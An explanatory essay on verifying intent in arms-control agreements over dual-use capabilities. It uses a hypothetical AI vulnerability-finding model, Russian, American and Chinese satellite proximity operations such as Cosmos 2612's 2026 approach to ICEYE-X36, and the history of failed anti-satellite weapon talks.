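# Verifying Intent in AI Agreements When the Same Capability Serves Peaceful and Hostile Ends

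## What does it mean to verify intent?

Verifying intent means establishing what a party to an agreement plans to do with a capability the agreement lets it keep. The problem arises in arms control wherever the same equipment serves peaceful and hostile ends. Banning the equipment would mean giving up too many peaceful uses, while banning only the hostile purpose leaves inspectors with nothing obvious to inspect. The problem is acute for artificial intelligence (AI) because many of its most useful abilities are also useful to an attacker.

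Suppose one state's health ministry uses an AI model to find flaws in the code of its hospitals' record systems, scanners and drug pumps. The model lists the flaws and writes a short program to exploit each one, since a working exploit is good evidence that a flaw is real. Engineers then fix the flaws. A second state buys the same chips, runs the same model over the same code and gets the same list and exploits, but its intelligence service uses them to break into a rival's hospitals. OpenAI's post *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) notes that defensive and offensive work in computer security often rely on the same knowledge and techniques.

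The two projects begin to differ only late, and even then they overlap. A defender also keeps its list secret until the patches are out, because early publication would help attackers. After the first state has patched its own hospitals, it could still use the list to attack any foreign hospital running the old version. A foreign observer who had watched everything up to that day could not tell the two states apart. There might be no difference to find if the first government had not yet decided what to do with the list.

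### Capability, use and intent

Capability is what an actor can do, use is what it is doing, and intent is what it means to do. The actor here is a government, a company or another group of people, not the AI system.

Outsiders can assess capability by looking at chips, buildings and staff, and anyone with access to a model can test it. Use is harder to see, since a scan of hospital software looks from outside like any other job in a data centre. But it happens on particular machines at a particular time and may leave a log, and an intrusion may leave traces on the victim's network. Intent has no particular time or place at which outsiders could observe it. The former US ambassador Roger Harrison wrote that "intentions are not verifiable" in *Space and Verification*, a study of whether states could check one another's compliance with rules for space. He allowed that a good system of checks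 can detect patterns of activity from which observers may infer intent. Samson (2026) described the same difficulty with satellites in *RPO Activities*, pointing out that a state that sees a foreign military craft approaching its own cannot know whether the craft has come to inspect, jam or grab it.

Intent also changes. Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) notes that leaders who sincerely favour the existing order cannot bind their successors, or even themselves, to keep favouring it. Even a perfectly accurate assessment of a government's intent would therefore go out of date, perhaps at the next election. The health ministry's list of flaws would still exist after the minister who ordered it had left office.

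One way around this is to set a standard that doesn't require knowing what someone is thinking. *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, by the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, sets out what outsiders would need to believe before they could regard an AI developer or user as no significant danger to them. They would need to be confident that it will not cause a catastrophe by accident, help others cause one, or let thieves take its technology and cause one. They would also need to know that its statements about risks, and about how people use its technology, are complete and true. Finally, they would need to know that it has no current plan to harm others and that, if this changed, they would see signs early enough to act.

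Only that last condition concerns intent, and it has two parts. The first is whether a plan exists today, which depends on what people are thinking. The second is whether a change of plan would show in time. Observers can at least study this by asking what the second state would have to do before its first break-in and who would notice. Brundage thought even this second part hard to show, because AI is so general and because the information that would reassure outsiders may expose secrets, private data or intellectual property. He added that some armed forces may not want to look harmless, since a frightening reputation deters attacks.

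### The security dilemma

Uncertainty about intent matters more because the steps a state takes to protect itself often make its neighbours less secure, a problem Jervis called the security dilemma. In his example, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any such navy could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies, whatever Britain intended. When Germany began to build a powerful navy before the First World War, Britain objected that it could only be an offensive weapon. Jervis thought the British were half right but overlooked what the Germans knew well, that Britain could use its fleet against German trade and colonies in any quarrel. The hospital case can follow the same pattern even if neither state has hostile intent. The first state's programme, with its specialists, machines and secret list, is just what its neighbour would expect an attacker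 to build. The neighbour starts its own programme as a precaution, which gives the first state a new reason to worry.

### Dual use and dual purpose

People commonly call such technology "dual use", but the phrase covers two different things. *A Lexicon for Outer Space Security* (Azcárate Ortega and Samson, 2023) separates them for satellites. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) and the Secure World Foundation, which works on the peaceful use of space, produced the lexicon jointly. A dual-use object, such as a navigation satellite, has both civilian and military functions. A dual-purpose object has a benign job, such as removing debris or servicing other satellites, but somebody could repurpose it to do harm. One object can be both. Azcárate Ortega and Samson warned that not every state accepts the distinction and that neither phrase is a term of art in international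 law.

Writers on AI tend to use "dual use" for both the distinction between civilian and military uses and the one between defensive and offensive uses. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey 2024), a paper on general-purpose models and international security, uses the phrase in the first sense: a model that helps doctors with diagnosis could also sort casualties on a battlefield, which is a military use but not an attack. OpenAI applied the phrase to defensive and offensive hacking, which is closer to what the lexicon calls dual purpose.

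An agreement would have to separate benign use from harmful use, and checking who owns a model does not do that. Suppose two states agreed to keep flaw-finding models in civilian hands. An army that used one to patch software in military hospitals would violate the agreement, while a civilian agency that used one to break into foreign hospitals would comply. Technologies also differ in distinguishability, meaning how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian use, and Hickey rated general-purpose AI fairly low.

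The same problem affects the definition of a space weapon. Some states have proposed defining it as an object produced or converted to do damage. According to the lexicon, critics reply that some objects are neutral in themselves and that only the actor's intent determines whether they do harm.

### Monitoring and verification

Monitoring means gathering information about what another party does, and verification means using that information to judge whether the party is keeping an agreement. UNIDIR's *Verification for Outer Space Security* (2024), a background paper for a group of government experts, divides the process into three phases: monitoring, technical analysis of the results, and a judgement on compliance. Even if the data are objective, the judgement is often political, because a government weighs more than the evidence before it accuses another of cheating.

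Monitoring can happen without a treaty, but verification needs an obligation to measure conduct against. For Harrison, that obligation had to be specific, binding, and about actions that others can observe. A promise to use AI responsibly would fail his test no matter how many sensors the other side had.

Nobody expects verification to catch every violation. UNIDIR's *Constant Vigilance* (2023), an earlier study of space, lists three goals for it: to detect and deter violations in good time, to make cheating harder and more expensive, and to build confidence between the parties. Harrison's standard, written for the United States, was that it could detect cheating that alters the strategic balance, or might later do so, early enough to respond. He thought this standard was easier to meet in space because states take decades to develop and deploy space systems. The hospital case has no such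 delay, because the second state needs only an order, and no new machines, to go from finding flaws to using them.

States monitor one another partly by national technical means, which are their own satellites, sensors and intelligence, operated without the other side's help. In 1988 the UN Disarmament Commission agreed 16 principles of verification, which include national technical means alongside international ones and on-site inspections. Under these principles, an agreement should commit each party not to interfere with agreed methods of checking or hide things from them. The last principle is that verification must cover all relevant weapons, facilities, locations and activities. Negotiators can list these for missiles, but for a flaw-finding model the list might include every data centre able to run one.

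Each party's ability to verify independently also matters. Harrison argued that no major power will accept serious limits in space without it, and that the power least able to check the others therefore determines how much they can all agree to.

A confidence-building measure, such as a notification, a hotline or a visit, is more modest. It reduces the risk that one side misreads the other but limits nobody's capability. The Secure World Foundation gives the example of the Hague Code of Conduct, under which countries declare when they plan to launch ballistic missiles. A neighbour who expects a launch is less likely to mistake it for an attack. The first state in the hospital case could similarly announce its scan in advance and name an official to answer questions. That might calm its neighbours, but it would not prove that nobody kept a copy of the list.

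### Where a purpose could show in AI

Knowing how people make and run a model helps show where these checks could apply. The definitions here follow the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts. A model is a program that turns inputs into outputs such as text or computer code. Developers train it on very large amounts of data, repeatedly adjusting its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it. The first stage of training needs the most computation and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Later, with far less effort, developers can fine-tune the model by training it further on material selected for a particular task. Compute is the amount of calculation all this takes, counted in operations, though people also use the word for the chips.

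Running a finished model is called inference, and anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can do it. Some developers publish their weights for download. After that, no one can recall them, and users can run the model where nobody is watching. An AI agent is a system built around a model. It uses tools such as a web browser and takes many steps towards a goal with little or no human oversight.

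In the hospital case, the two states may hold identical weights, and inspecting them would not reveal what either state wants. The difference appears at inference, when users give the model tasks and connect it to a test copy of hospital software in one country and to a rival's live network in the other. Hickey looked for the line between civilian and military AI at four points in a model's life (its inputs, capabilities, applications and deployment) and found ambiguity at all of them. For instance, the compute that a state sets aside for climate modelling could also run simulations for military planners.

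### What a rule can attach to

Whatever its aim, an agreement can apply its rules to roughly four kinds of things, and Harrison's history of verification includes a precedent for each.

| The rule attaches to | Precedent | Equivalent for the flaw-finding model |
|---|---|---|
| Possession | The treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces eliminated a class of missiles | No state may hold a model above a set level of skill |
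| Quantity | US–Soviet nuclear agreements limited launchers, and later warheads | No state may run such models on more than a set amount of compute |
| Behaviour | The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water | No state may run such a model against foreign hospital networks |
| Effect | The Outer Space Treaty requires states to avoid harmful contamination of space | No state may disable a foreign hospital's systems |

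A possession rule treats the two states alike, and would take the tool away from the one that is patching its hospitals. A quantity rule, which caps the scale of the work, has a milder form of the same fault, because an allowance large enough to protect a country's hospitals is probably large enough to attack another country's. A behaviour rule separates the two states if somebody sees the act and can tell who did it. An effect rule also separates them, but only after the damage is done. It would not cover an intruder who stays in a hospital network for a year without damaging it, but would cover a state that crashed a foreign system by mistake.

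An inspector can look for a forbidden object, count permitted ones, watch for an act or assess damage, but intent, such as a minister's plan, offers nothing comparable to examine. Even a rule about one of those four things may still be impossible to check. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the production of biological weapons, which Harrison described as inherently undetectable by outside observers. The test ban, by contrast, covered only what the parties were confident each could verify by its own means, in Harrison's account. During the negotiations, the Soviet Union held that both sides could already verify a ban without on-site inspections, while the United States replied that monitors could detect only the largest tests with certainty. The treaty they settled on left out underground explosions.

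Recent work on space arms control tends to focus on behaviour when equipment has both peaceful and hostile uses. The Aerospace Corporation (2024) proposed identifying dangerous behaviours instead of counting dangerous systems. In the same year, a UN expert group quoted by Samson suggested that verifying dual-use systems might involve monitoring their use as well as their characteristics. In the hospital case, an inspector following this approach would ask what each government had run its model against. A complete and accurate log would reveal the break-in once it had begun, but until then the two governments' logs could be identical.

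## Why is it hard to tell an inspector satellite from a weapon?

An inspector satellite approaches other satellites to photograph them or listen to their signals. A co-orbital anti-satellite weapon manoeuvres near its target before attacking it. Both carry out a rendezvous and proximity operation, a series of manoeuvres that brings one spacecraft close to another and keeps it there. Outsiders can follow those manoeuvres from the ground with telescopes and radars, so they learn far more about them than about a job running in a foreign data centre. But they mostly cannot see the equipment on board, and tracking does not reveal the operators' orders.

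### How one satellite approaches another

An operator first has to match the target's orbital plane. Every orbit lies in a plane through the centre of the Earth, and two angles define that plane. One is its tilt to the equator, called the inclination, and the other marks where the satellite crosses the equator heading north. If two satellites are at the same height but in different planes, their orbits cross at two points, where the satellites may pass each other at very high speed.

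Turning the plane is expensive because the satellite has to redirect its motion, and at a height of 550 kilometres it is moving at about 7.6 kilometres a second. Engineers measure the cost as a change in velocity, or delta-v, which determines how much fuel the satellite burns:

Δv = 2v sin(θ/2)

Here v is the orbital speed and θ is the angle between the old plane and the new one. Turning the plane by one degree takes a velocity change of about 130 metres a second. A right-angle turn would take 10.7 kilometres a second, more than the satellite's orbital speed. The Earth's equatorial bulge slowly swings every orbital plane around the planet at a rate that depends on height and inclination. A patient operator can therefore leave a satellite in a slightly different orbit until its plane lines up with the desired plane. The satellite must then correct its inclination, or the planes will drift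 apart again.

The operator next has to match the target's height and period, the time one orbit takes. A lower satellite goes round faster, so a pursuer catches up by dropping below its target. Speeding up would make it fall behind, because that lifts it into a higher, slower orbit. At an altitude of 550 kilometres, a satellite one kilometre below its target gains about 9.4 kilometres on it with each orbit, or some 140 kilometres a day. The operator also has to match the shape of the target's orbit, or the gap will widen and narrow during each orbit.

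Once the pursuer has caught up, it returns to the target's height and closes in with small burns. It usually needs its own cameras, radar or laser rangefinder for this, because tracking from the ground is too coarse. It can then hold position ahead of or behind the target on the same orbit, or take a slightly different orbit that makes it appear to circle the target. Thin air still slows the two craft at different rates, so the pursuer has to keep making small corrections.

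These steps use very different amounts of fuel, so fuel can matter more than distance when judging an approach. In October 2026 the Russian military satellite Cosmos 2612 closed a gap of more than 320 kilometres in about a day. If the orbital planes already match, an approach at that pace needs an orbit only about two kilometres lower. Entering that orbit takes a velocity change of a little over one metre per second, and leaving it takes the same again. Turning the plane by 0.8 degrees, as the Russian operators had done in May, takes about 106 metres per second. Anyone watching only the distance would have had a day's warning, but the plane change, which used far more fuel, had come five months earlier.

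A short distance between satellites can also raise a false alarm. The tracking website Orbital Radar calculated in *COSMOS 1862 ⟷ ICEYE-X7* (2026) that a Soviet-era satellite would come within 6.78 kilometres of a Finnish radar satellite on 23 June. They would pass each other nearly head-on at a relative speed of 15 kilometres a second and be within ten kilometres of each other for less than one second, so neither could inspect or grab the other.

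Most satellites cannot refuel, so every manoeuvre shortens their working lives. In *Checkmate?*, written for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, Juliana Suess called fuel essentially the currency of space operations. An operator who uses a lot of it to reach one particular orbit probably wants something there, but the fuel use does not show whether the aim is inspection or attack.

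### What a close approach may be for

The main hostile or intrusive uses of a close approach all have peaceful counterparts that need similar equipment.

| Possible purpose | What it needs | Peaceful counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Photographing | A camera and a suitable viewing angle, perhaps only a brief pass | Checking one's own satellite for damage |
| Listening | An antenna and time near the target or in its radio beam | Tracing a source of radio interference |
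| Jamming | A transmitter that can reach the target's receiver | Relaying communications |
| Blinding | A laser or other strong source pointed at a sensor | Measuring distance by laser before docking |
| Releasing an object | A smaller craft or projectile carried inside | Deploying small satellites |
| Grabbing | An arm, net or docking device, and almost no relative speed | Refuelling, repairing or removing debris |

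Some of the purposes in the table are much easier to carry out at close range. Radio strength falls with the square of the distance, so a jammer one kilometre from a satellite needs roughly 300,000 times less power than one on the ground 550 kilometres below, other things being equal. Distance can also rule out some purposes, since a satellite that stays 50 kilometres away cannot grab anything. But a craft holding position within a kilometre could be preparing for any purpose in the table, so the closest approaches may be the hardest to interpret.

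### Cosmos 2612 and ICEYE-X36

Russia launched Cosmos 2612 and five other military satellites from Plesetsk on 16 April 2026. The Russian space agency confirmed only that the payload served the defence ministry. According to Meduza's *Four Russian military satellites came within 13 kilometers of a radar satellite*, five of the six started in orbits 547 kilometres high, at an inclination of 96.95 degrees. Between 14 and 20 May, satellites from this group raised their inclination by about 0.8 degrees. Cosmos 2610, 2611, 2612 and 2613 ended up in almost the same orbital plane as ICEYE-X36, a commercial radar satellite that can produce images through cloud and darkness. The American arm of ICEYE, a company founded in Finland, operates X36.

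On 29 May a fifth satellite, Cosmos 2614, passed X36 four times in two and a half hours, at distances of 13 to 18 kilometres according to Meduza. Supercluster reported that COMSPOC, an American firm that makes tracking software, put the closest pass in the same encounter at 43 kilometres. Estimates for a single event can therefore differ by a factor of three.

Several specialists doubted at the time that Russia was pursuing X36. The astronomer Jonathan McDowell told Meduza that all kinds of satellites use that height, and that a pursuer would have to keep a stable distance of a few hundred kilometres at most, which these satellites were not doing. Marco Langbroek, a Dutch satellite tracker, noted that ICEYE had more than 40 satellites, so a Russian one could easily end up near one by chance. Bart Hendrickx, who studies the Russian space programme, asked why anybody would need five satellites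 to inspect one whose design was public. However, the analyst Greg Gillinger of the firm Integrity ISR found that X36 was the nearest satellite to the Russian group in that plane. The Russians had also burned fuel to reach the plane instead of launching into it. That was good reason for suspicion but not proof, because many Earth-observation satellites use a similar inclination at that height to pass over each place at about the same local time every day.

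Hendrickx had advised watching what the satellites did next. Cosmos 2612 manoeuvred on 30 September and on 12, 15 and 16 October, matching X36's height, period and orbital shape. The 12 October manoeuvre also almost exactly aligned the two orbital planes, according to an Integrity ISR analysis reported in the Russian business daily Коммерсантъ (*Западные наблюдатели заметили опасное сближение российского спутника с финским*, 2026). Langbroek dropped his doubts and called the manoeuvres clearly designed to bring the two satellites together (SatTrackCam Leiden, *KOSMOS 2612 and ICEYE-X36*, 2026). LeoLabs, a company that tracks objects in orbit, described what appeared to be a deliberate approach but added that "the intent remains uncertain" (Novelly, *Russia nears U.S. satellite, raising alarm about intent*, 2026).

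#### How close did it come?

LeoLabs put the gap between the satellites at about five kilometres on 16 October. The next day a satellite belonging to Vantor, an American imaging company, photographed them about 1.02 kilometres apart. *New image shows Russian approach of U.S. satellite* (Novelly, 2026) also gave LeoLabs' figure for the closest distance, roughly a third of a mile (just over 500 metres). Langbroek, quoted by Meduza (2026), estimated that the satellites were closest at 01:35 GMT on 18 October, when they were between 26 and 470 metres apart.

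The range is that wide because Langbroek worked from two-line elements, the short sets of orbital figures that the US military publishes, which can easily be wrong by several hundred metres. The 26 metres is the lower end of his range, not a measurement. The same number appears in Orbital Radar's *COSMOS 2612 ⟷ ICEYE-X36* (2026), but for the afternoon of 19 October, at almost no relative speed. The website gets its figures by projecting published orbits forward, and a projection goes wrong if a satellite manoeuvres after the last update. Cosmos 2612 manoeuvred on 18 October, and LeoLabs reported that it began drifting away that day, so the 19 October figure is probably an artefact of the projection.

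Even at the upper estimates, the approach was unusually close. Hendrickx told Meduza that he knew of no earlier encounter at such close range in low Earth orbit. He presumably meant encounters between different countries' satellites, because two Russian satellites, Cosmos 2581 and Cosmos 2583, came within about three metres of each other in April 2025. COMSPOC's account in *'Whatever Russia is testing, it's sophisticated'* describes several fine manoeuvres to hold the formation. Russia had therefore already practised on its own satellites most of what it would need to approach a foreign one.

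*Russia's "Cat-and-Mouse" Maneuvers Near ICEYE Radar Satellite* (David, 2026) reports that Langbroek thought the manoeuvre of 18 October could be either a departure or the start of another approach. A satellite that leaves but stays in the same orbital plane can return using very little fuel.

#### What the two sides said

ICEYE's American arm said that it was tracking the situation closely and had designed its constellation for continuity and resilience. It did not say whether X36 had suffered interference. This matters because jamming would show up first in the operator's own data, while listening might leave no trace. The US Defense Department declined to comment to Novelly. A Ukrainian official told him that the country's military had not known about the October manoeuvres, although it had heard about those in spring and summer.

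In *Орбитальный контроль* (2026), an article in the Russian government newspaper Российская газета, the military analyst Yuri Knutov said the approach broke no international law. He argued that states often disguise military and reconnaissance satellites as civilian ones, and that Russia would prevent the use of Western commercial satellites for spying. Knutov was not speaking for the government, but his position resembles a warning from the Russian diplomat Konstantin Vorontsov, who told the United Nations in 2022 that "quasi-civilian" satellites could become legitimate targets for retaliation.

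Space Scout's *Russian Military Satellite Flies Within Kilometer of American Satellite Supporting Ukrainian Military* (2026) called the approach a likely serious violation of international law. However, Aaron Brynildson, who teaches space law at the University of Mississippi, told Novelly that no strict legal limit exists on how close satellites may come, though countries generally keep them about ten kilometres apart. Past space negotiations have included proposals for such a limit.

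#### Which motive fits?

Russia's reasons are unclear partly because no one can say for certain whether X36 collects intelligence for Ukraine. The US Space Force said that Ukraine uses the satellite for intelligence, but the Ukrainian official was unsure about X36. In 2024 Ukrainian military intelligence said that it had been using an ICEYE satellite for almost two years. That cannot have been X36, which reached orbit only that year. X36 may still supply Ukraine under a wider agreement that Meduza's *Russian military satellite comes dangerously close to a radar satellite* (2026) dates to January 2026. The Russians may also have picked the wrong satellite, or not cared which one they picked.

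Suess considered three possible motives for the May manoeuvres. The first was intimidation. Russia might have hoped to frighten the operator into moving X36, which would disturb its coverage of Ukraine and use up fuel. X36 weighs under 100 kilograms and probably carries little fuel. But it had not moved, and Suess doubted that Russia would use so much of four new satellites' fuel on a threat alone.

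She thought Russia was more likely to interfere with the satellite without physically damaging it. Russia could intercept the radar data for its own use or jam the link to the ground. Ukraine's defence ministry had said that 38% of ICEYE's data contributed directly to strikes. She doubted that Russia wanted to photograph the satellite, because its capabilities are public. ICEYE also openly advertises its work for armed forces, which weakens Knutov's suggestion that Russia was exposing a disguised spy satellite.

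The last possibility Suess raised was a physical attack, which she considered unlikely but did not rule out. No state has destroyed another's satellite, and countries that tested destructive weapons in space targeted their own satellites. Suess added that Russia might expect a weak response to an attack on a commercial satellite, which weakens deterrence somewhat.

The October approach fits all three motives better than the May manoeuvres did. A distance of a few hundred metres makes jamming and interception easier, looks more threatening and would leave the target less time to react. The Russian satellite then moved off, and no damage was reported in the next few days. This makes an attack already under way less likely, but the approach could still have been a rehearsal for one. An observer quoted in Eckel's *Star Wars* saw "potential hostile intent" but thought Russia was more likely sending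 a signal. Georgy Trishkin, a Russian launch analyst, wrote on Telegram that the aim was to make the target waste fuel avoiding its pursuer, which is close to one part of Suess's first motive.

Hours before the closest approach, Langbroek warned on SatTrackCam Leiden that a sudden failure of X36 would look very suspicious but would be hard to attribute to Cosmos 2612 beyond doubt. Satellites fail for many reasons, and it is difficult to examine a failed one in orbit.

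### Earlier Russian cases

Cosmos 2612 came after more than a decade of Russian approaches to other countries' satellites. One series took place in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, where a satellite appears fixed in the sky. Russia launched a satellite called Luch there in 2014, and it spent years moving from one foreign communications satellite to another. In 2018 the French defence minister, Florence Parly, accused Russia of using it to spy on Athena-Fidus, a French-Italian military communications satellite. In February 2026 news outlets reported Luch craft pursuing satellites operated by Intelsat and Eutelsat, according to Meduza. Long stays beside communications satellites suggest eavesdropping, and few observers have interpreted them as preparation for a physical attack.

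One sequence of events is harder to explain as inspection. In November 2019 Russia launched Cosmos 2542, which soon released a smaller satellite, Cosmos 2543. In January 2020 amateur trackers noticed that Cosmos 2542 had matched its orbit to that of USA 245, an American spy satellite, and could observe it repeatedly from a few hundred kilometres away or less. General John Raymond, then head of the US Space Force, publicly called this behaviour unusual and disturbing. Up to that point the behaviour was consistent with photography, which is also roughly what American inspector satellites do.

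On 15 July 2020 Cosmos 2543, by then near another Russian satellite, released an object at well over 100 metres a second, according to public tracking data. US Space Command called this a non-destructive test of an anti-satellite weapon. The Russian defence ministry said it had used a small spacecraft to inspect one of its own satellites.

The speed is the strongest evidence against the Russian explanation. An object released at 100 metres a second is six kilometres away after a minute, and it would have to burn as much fuel again to stop. An operator who wanted a close look would release it far more slowly. Russia had also released an object in 2017, at a lower but still surprisingly high speed. Someone could propose a peaceful reason for releasing objects this fast, perhaps a test of tracking sensors, but they would have to explain why Russia described the 2020 event as an inspection.

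### American and Chinese satellites

The United States also flies inspector satellites. Its Geosynchronous Space Situational Awareness Program (GSSAP) began launching satellites in pairs in 2014. They drift near the geostationary belt and approach other satellites to photograph them. The US military openly says they carry out proximity operations. A telescope network run from Russia has recorded many such approaches, including some to Russian and Chinese satellites. In January 2022, a GSSAP satellite approached two newly launched Chinese satellites, Shiyan-12-01 and Shiyan-12-02, which both moved away.

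After the American accusation of July 2020, the Russian foreign ministry replied that the United States and Britain kept quiet about their own work on turning inspection and repair satellites into weapons. The reply conveniently changed the subject, but it has some merit. An outsider looking only at orbital tracks would see American GSSAP satellites approaching foreign satellites without permission, much as Russia's Luch does. Americans trust the purpose of their own satellites because they know, or believe they know, who gives the orders. Russian officials can't see that evidence and have little reason to take it on trust.

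China's Shijian-21 shows the same ambiguity, though what it did was plainly useful. China launched it in October 2021, saying that it would test ways to reduce space debris. It docked with a dead Chinese navigation satellite and, in January 2022, towed it out of the geostationary belt to an orbit where it would be less of a hazard. Shijian-21 then returned, having done just what a debris-removal service should do.

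The operation also showed that China could capture a satellite that was not designed for it and tow it out of its orbit. Doing so to a working military satellite would disable it without creating debris. General James Dickinson, then commander of US Space Command, had raised this concern with Congress in 2021 about an earlier Chinese satellite, Shijian-17, saying that a future system could use a robotic arm like its own to grapple other satellites. Shijian-21 is a clear example of a dual-purpose object, and its success at a benign task increased concern because it demonstrated a capability that could also be used for a hostile one.

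### Why assessments of the Russian satellites differ

The US Space Force describes some Russian satellites as "probable orbital ASAT [anti-satellite] prototypes" in its public fact sheet on space threats. The Secure World Foundation is more cautious in its surveys of weapons and related technology in space. It has judged that most of Russia's proximity operations are consistent with surveillance and inspection, but that the high-speed releases suggest at least some of the activity is related to weapons.

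Both assessments treat the releases as evidence of weapons work, so they disagree mainly about the other satellites. American officials have judged those partly by their resemblance to earlier ones. In May 2024 they called the newly launched Cosmos 2576 a likely weapon, saying that it resembled payloads from 2019 and 2022 and shared an orbit with a US government satellite. Russia denied it. This reasoning is sound if the later satellites have the same design as the earlier ones, but outsiders can check only the orbit, the launch site and perhaps the size. The Space Force may know more from classified sensors or intercepted communications. As Novelly noted, secrecy about those capabilities makes it hard for the government to share what it knows, and companies such as LeoLabs and Vantor have partly filled the gap. These companies can supply more tracks and photographs, but not the design documents.

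The two bodies are also answering slightly different questions. Calling a satellite a prototype weapon is a claim about what its designers built it to become, whereas the Foundation's judgement is about what the satellites have done so far. Both descriptions would fit a prototype that has only ever photographed other satellites. A military service also has reason to lean towards calling a satellite a weapon, because it could lose one of its own in a war if it mistakes a weapon for an inspector, while the opposite mistake costs money and adds to suspicion.

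Of the behaviour on public record, the high-speed release best distinguishes a weapon from an inspector. Nobody has publicly reported one from a GSSAP satellite, and accounts of the October 2026 encounter describe manoeuvres but no release. On that evidence, the Foundation's approach would classify Cosmos 2612 as an inspector for now, although it came far closer to its target than the satellite that shadowed USA 245.

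## Why did talks to ban anti-satellite weapons fail, and what have states tried since?

The United States and the Soviet Union first negotiated over anti-satellite weapons in 1978, but no treaty has ever banned them. A decade earlier, they had agreed to a narrower ban that covered nuclear weapons in orbit but gave no one the right to inspect satellites.

### The 1967 ban on nuclear weapons in orbit

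The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states from placing nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit. It also forbids weapons tests and military bases on the Moon, and requires stations there to be open to visitors from other parties. It does not require similar access to objects in orbit.

American officials accepted this because they trusted their own intelligence. When the United Nations General Assembly called for a ban in 1963, they estimated that American tracking systems could detect launches and objects in orbit. They also saw little reason for the Soviet Union to cheat, since a bomb in orbit costs more than one on a missile, is less accurate and passes over its target only at certain times. The Joint Chiefs of Staff told the Senate that they remained concerned about verification. Radar could show that an object was in orbit but not whether it held a warhead, so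 the ban depended on a judgement about Soviet interests as well as on tracking.

The Soviet Union was soon testing a missile that would put its warhead into a low orbit and bring it down before it completed a full circuit. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, said in November 1967 that this did not break the Outer Space Treaty, because the weapon did not complete an orbit and the test flights carried no warheads.

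The treaty did not cover other weapons in orbit or anything fired from the ground. At the time, the United States kept nuclear-armed missiles on a Pacific island for use against satellites, and the Soviet Union began testing a co-orbital weapon in 1968.

In 2024 American officials accused Russia of developing a nuclear weapon for use in space, which Russia denied. The Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Acknowledges Space Weapons* (2026) reports that Russia then vetoed a Security Council resolution reaffirming the Outer Space Treaty, and that China abstained. American intelligence agencies had warned of the weapon before any was in orbit, much as officials in the 1960s had expected. But other governments had no inspections to rely on, so they had to decide whether to believe the United States.

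### The Cold War talks

By 1978 the Soviet Union had a working co-orbital weapon, designed to explode near its target. The United States was starting work on a small missile that an F-15 fighter could launch at satellites. President Jimmy Carter chose to develop the missile and negotiate at the same time. Delegations met in Helsinki in June 1978, and in Bern and Vienna in the first half of 1979.

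The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about which satellites to protect. The Soviets wanted to cover only the two countries' satellites and to keep a right to act against any that behaved in a hostile way. The Americans wanted to protect their allies' satellites too.

Soviet negotiators also asked the Americans to count the Space Shuttle as an anti-satellite weapon, because it would have a large cargo bay and a robotic arm for retrieving satellites. The Shuttle had not yet flown, and the Americans refused. In November 1984 a Shuttle crew collected two communications satellites from useless orbits and brought them home, so the Soviets had been right about the capability. The Shuttle would still have made a poor weapon. It was expensive, its launches were easy to see, and it would have taken astronauts up to a satellite that its owner might have rigged to explode. China's Shijian-21,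 which towed away a dead satellite in 2022, raises the same worry and carries no crew.

The talks lapsed after the Vienna round, and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 ended any prospect of reviving them soon. The Soviet Union then submitted two draft treaties to the United Nations. The first, in 1981, would have banned weapons of any kind in orbit, including aboard reusable crewed spacecraft, a reference to the Shuttle. The second, in 1983, would have required both sides to destroy their existing anti-satellite systems. That August the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, promised not to put anti-satellite weapons in space first, as long as other states did the same.

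President Ronald Reagan told Congress in a March 1984 report that his administration had found no further limits on anti-satellite weapons that it considered to be in the overall interest of the United States and its allies. One of its main arguments was that systems built for other missions could also destroy satellites, including long-range missiles, interceptors meant for incoming warheads and spacecraft designed to dock with others. No agreement would abolish all of these systems. The administration added that the United States and the Soviet Union each relied on only a few military satellites, so even a handful of hidden weapons could do great damage. Inspections strict enough to find those weapons might reveal the secrets of American spacecraft.

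Events later supported the first argument. In February 2008 the US Navy destroyed a failed American spy satellite with a ship-launched missile-defence interceptor with modified software. American officials said they wanted to stop a tank of toxic fuel from reaching the ground. Russian officials suspected a weapons test, which would have required the same shot.

But the administration's argument was weaker against a ban on tests, which would have had some value even if the capability remained. A general cannot rely on an interceptor never tried against a satellite as much as on a tested weapon. Congress took roughly that view. After a missile launched from an F-15 destroyed an American satellite in September 1985, Congress voted that December to bar further tests against objects in space as long as the Soviet Union refrained from its own. The air force gave up the missile in 1988.

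The last Cold War attempt came at the Geneva talks on nuclear and space arms, which opened in 1985. Soviet negotiators wanted to ban all "space-strike" weapons. Their main target was the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's plan for a partly space-based missile defence. An interceptor that can hit a warhead in space can usually hit a satellite, whose path is easier to predict, so Reagan could not accept a broad ban without giving up much of his plan. Between 1987 and 1989 the two sides argued mainly about what the existing treaty on missile defences allowed. In September 1989 the Soviet Union stopped insisting on a deal about space as a condition for cutting nuclear missiles, and so gave up most of its leverage.

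By then the Soviet Union had become more open to inspection. In 1988 Soviet diplomats proposed an international inspectorate that would examine payloads before launch. In July 1989 the Soviet Union let American visitors see a laser at its Sary Shagan test site that the Pentagon had portrayed as a possible anti-satellite weapon. The visitors found it far too weak to be one, which settled a dispute that satellite photographs had kept going for years. Pre-launch inspection was much harder for the United States to accept, because inspectors would have seen its spy satellites. Canada had studied an alternative called PAXSAT, a satellite that would approach others in orbit to determine their purpose. PAXSAT's own purpose would have been ambiguous, because a satellite that can approach others to inspect them could also be used to attack them.

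*Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe's study of arms control across 24 technologies, uses the failed anti-satellite talks as its example of a case where negotiators could neither detect cheating nor accept the disclosure needed to detect it. This fits the Reagan report and the fate of the launch-site inspectorate. But the study deliberately sets politics aside to isolate the effect of technology, and politics mattered a great deal in these talks. In 1978 the Soviet Union had an anti-satellite weapon and the United States wanted one. After 1983 the American president wanted interceptors in space. Verification was a real obstacle to a full ban, but it does not explain why the two governments never signed a test ban, which they could largely have monitored and which both followed in practice for several years.

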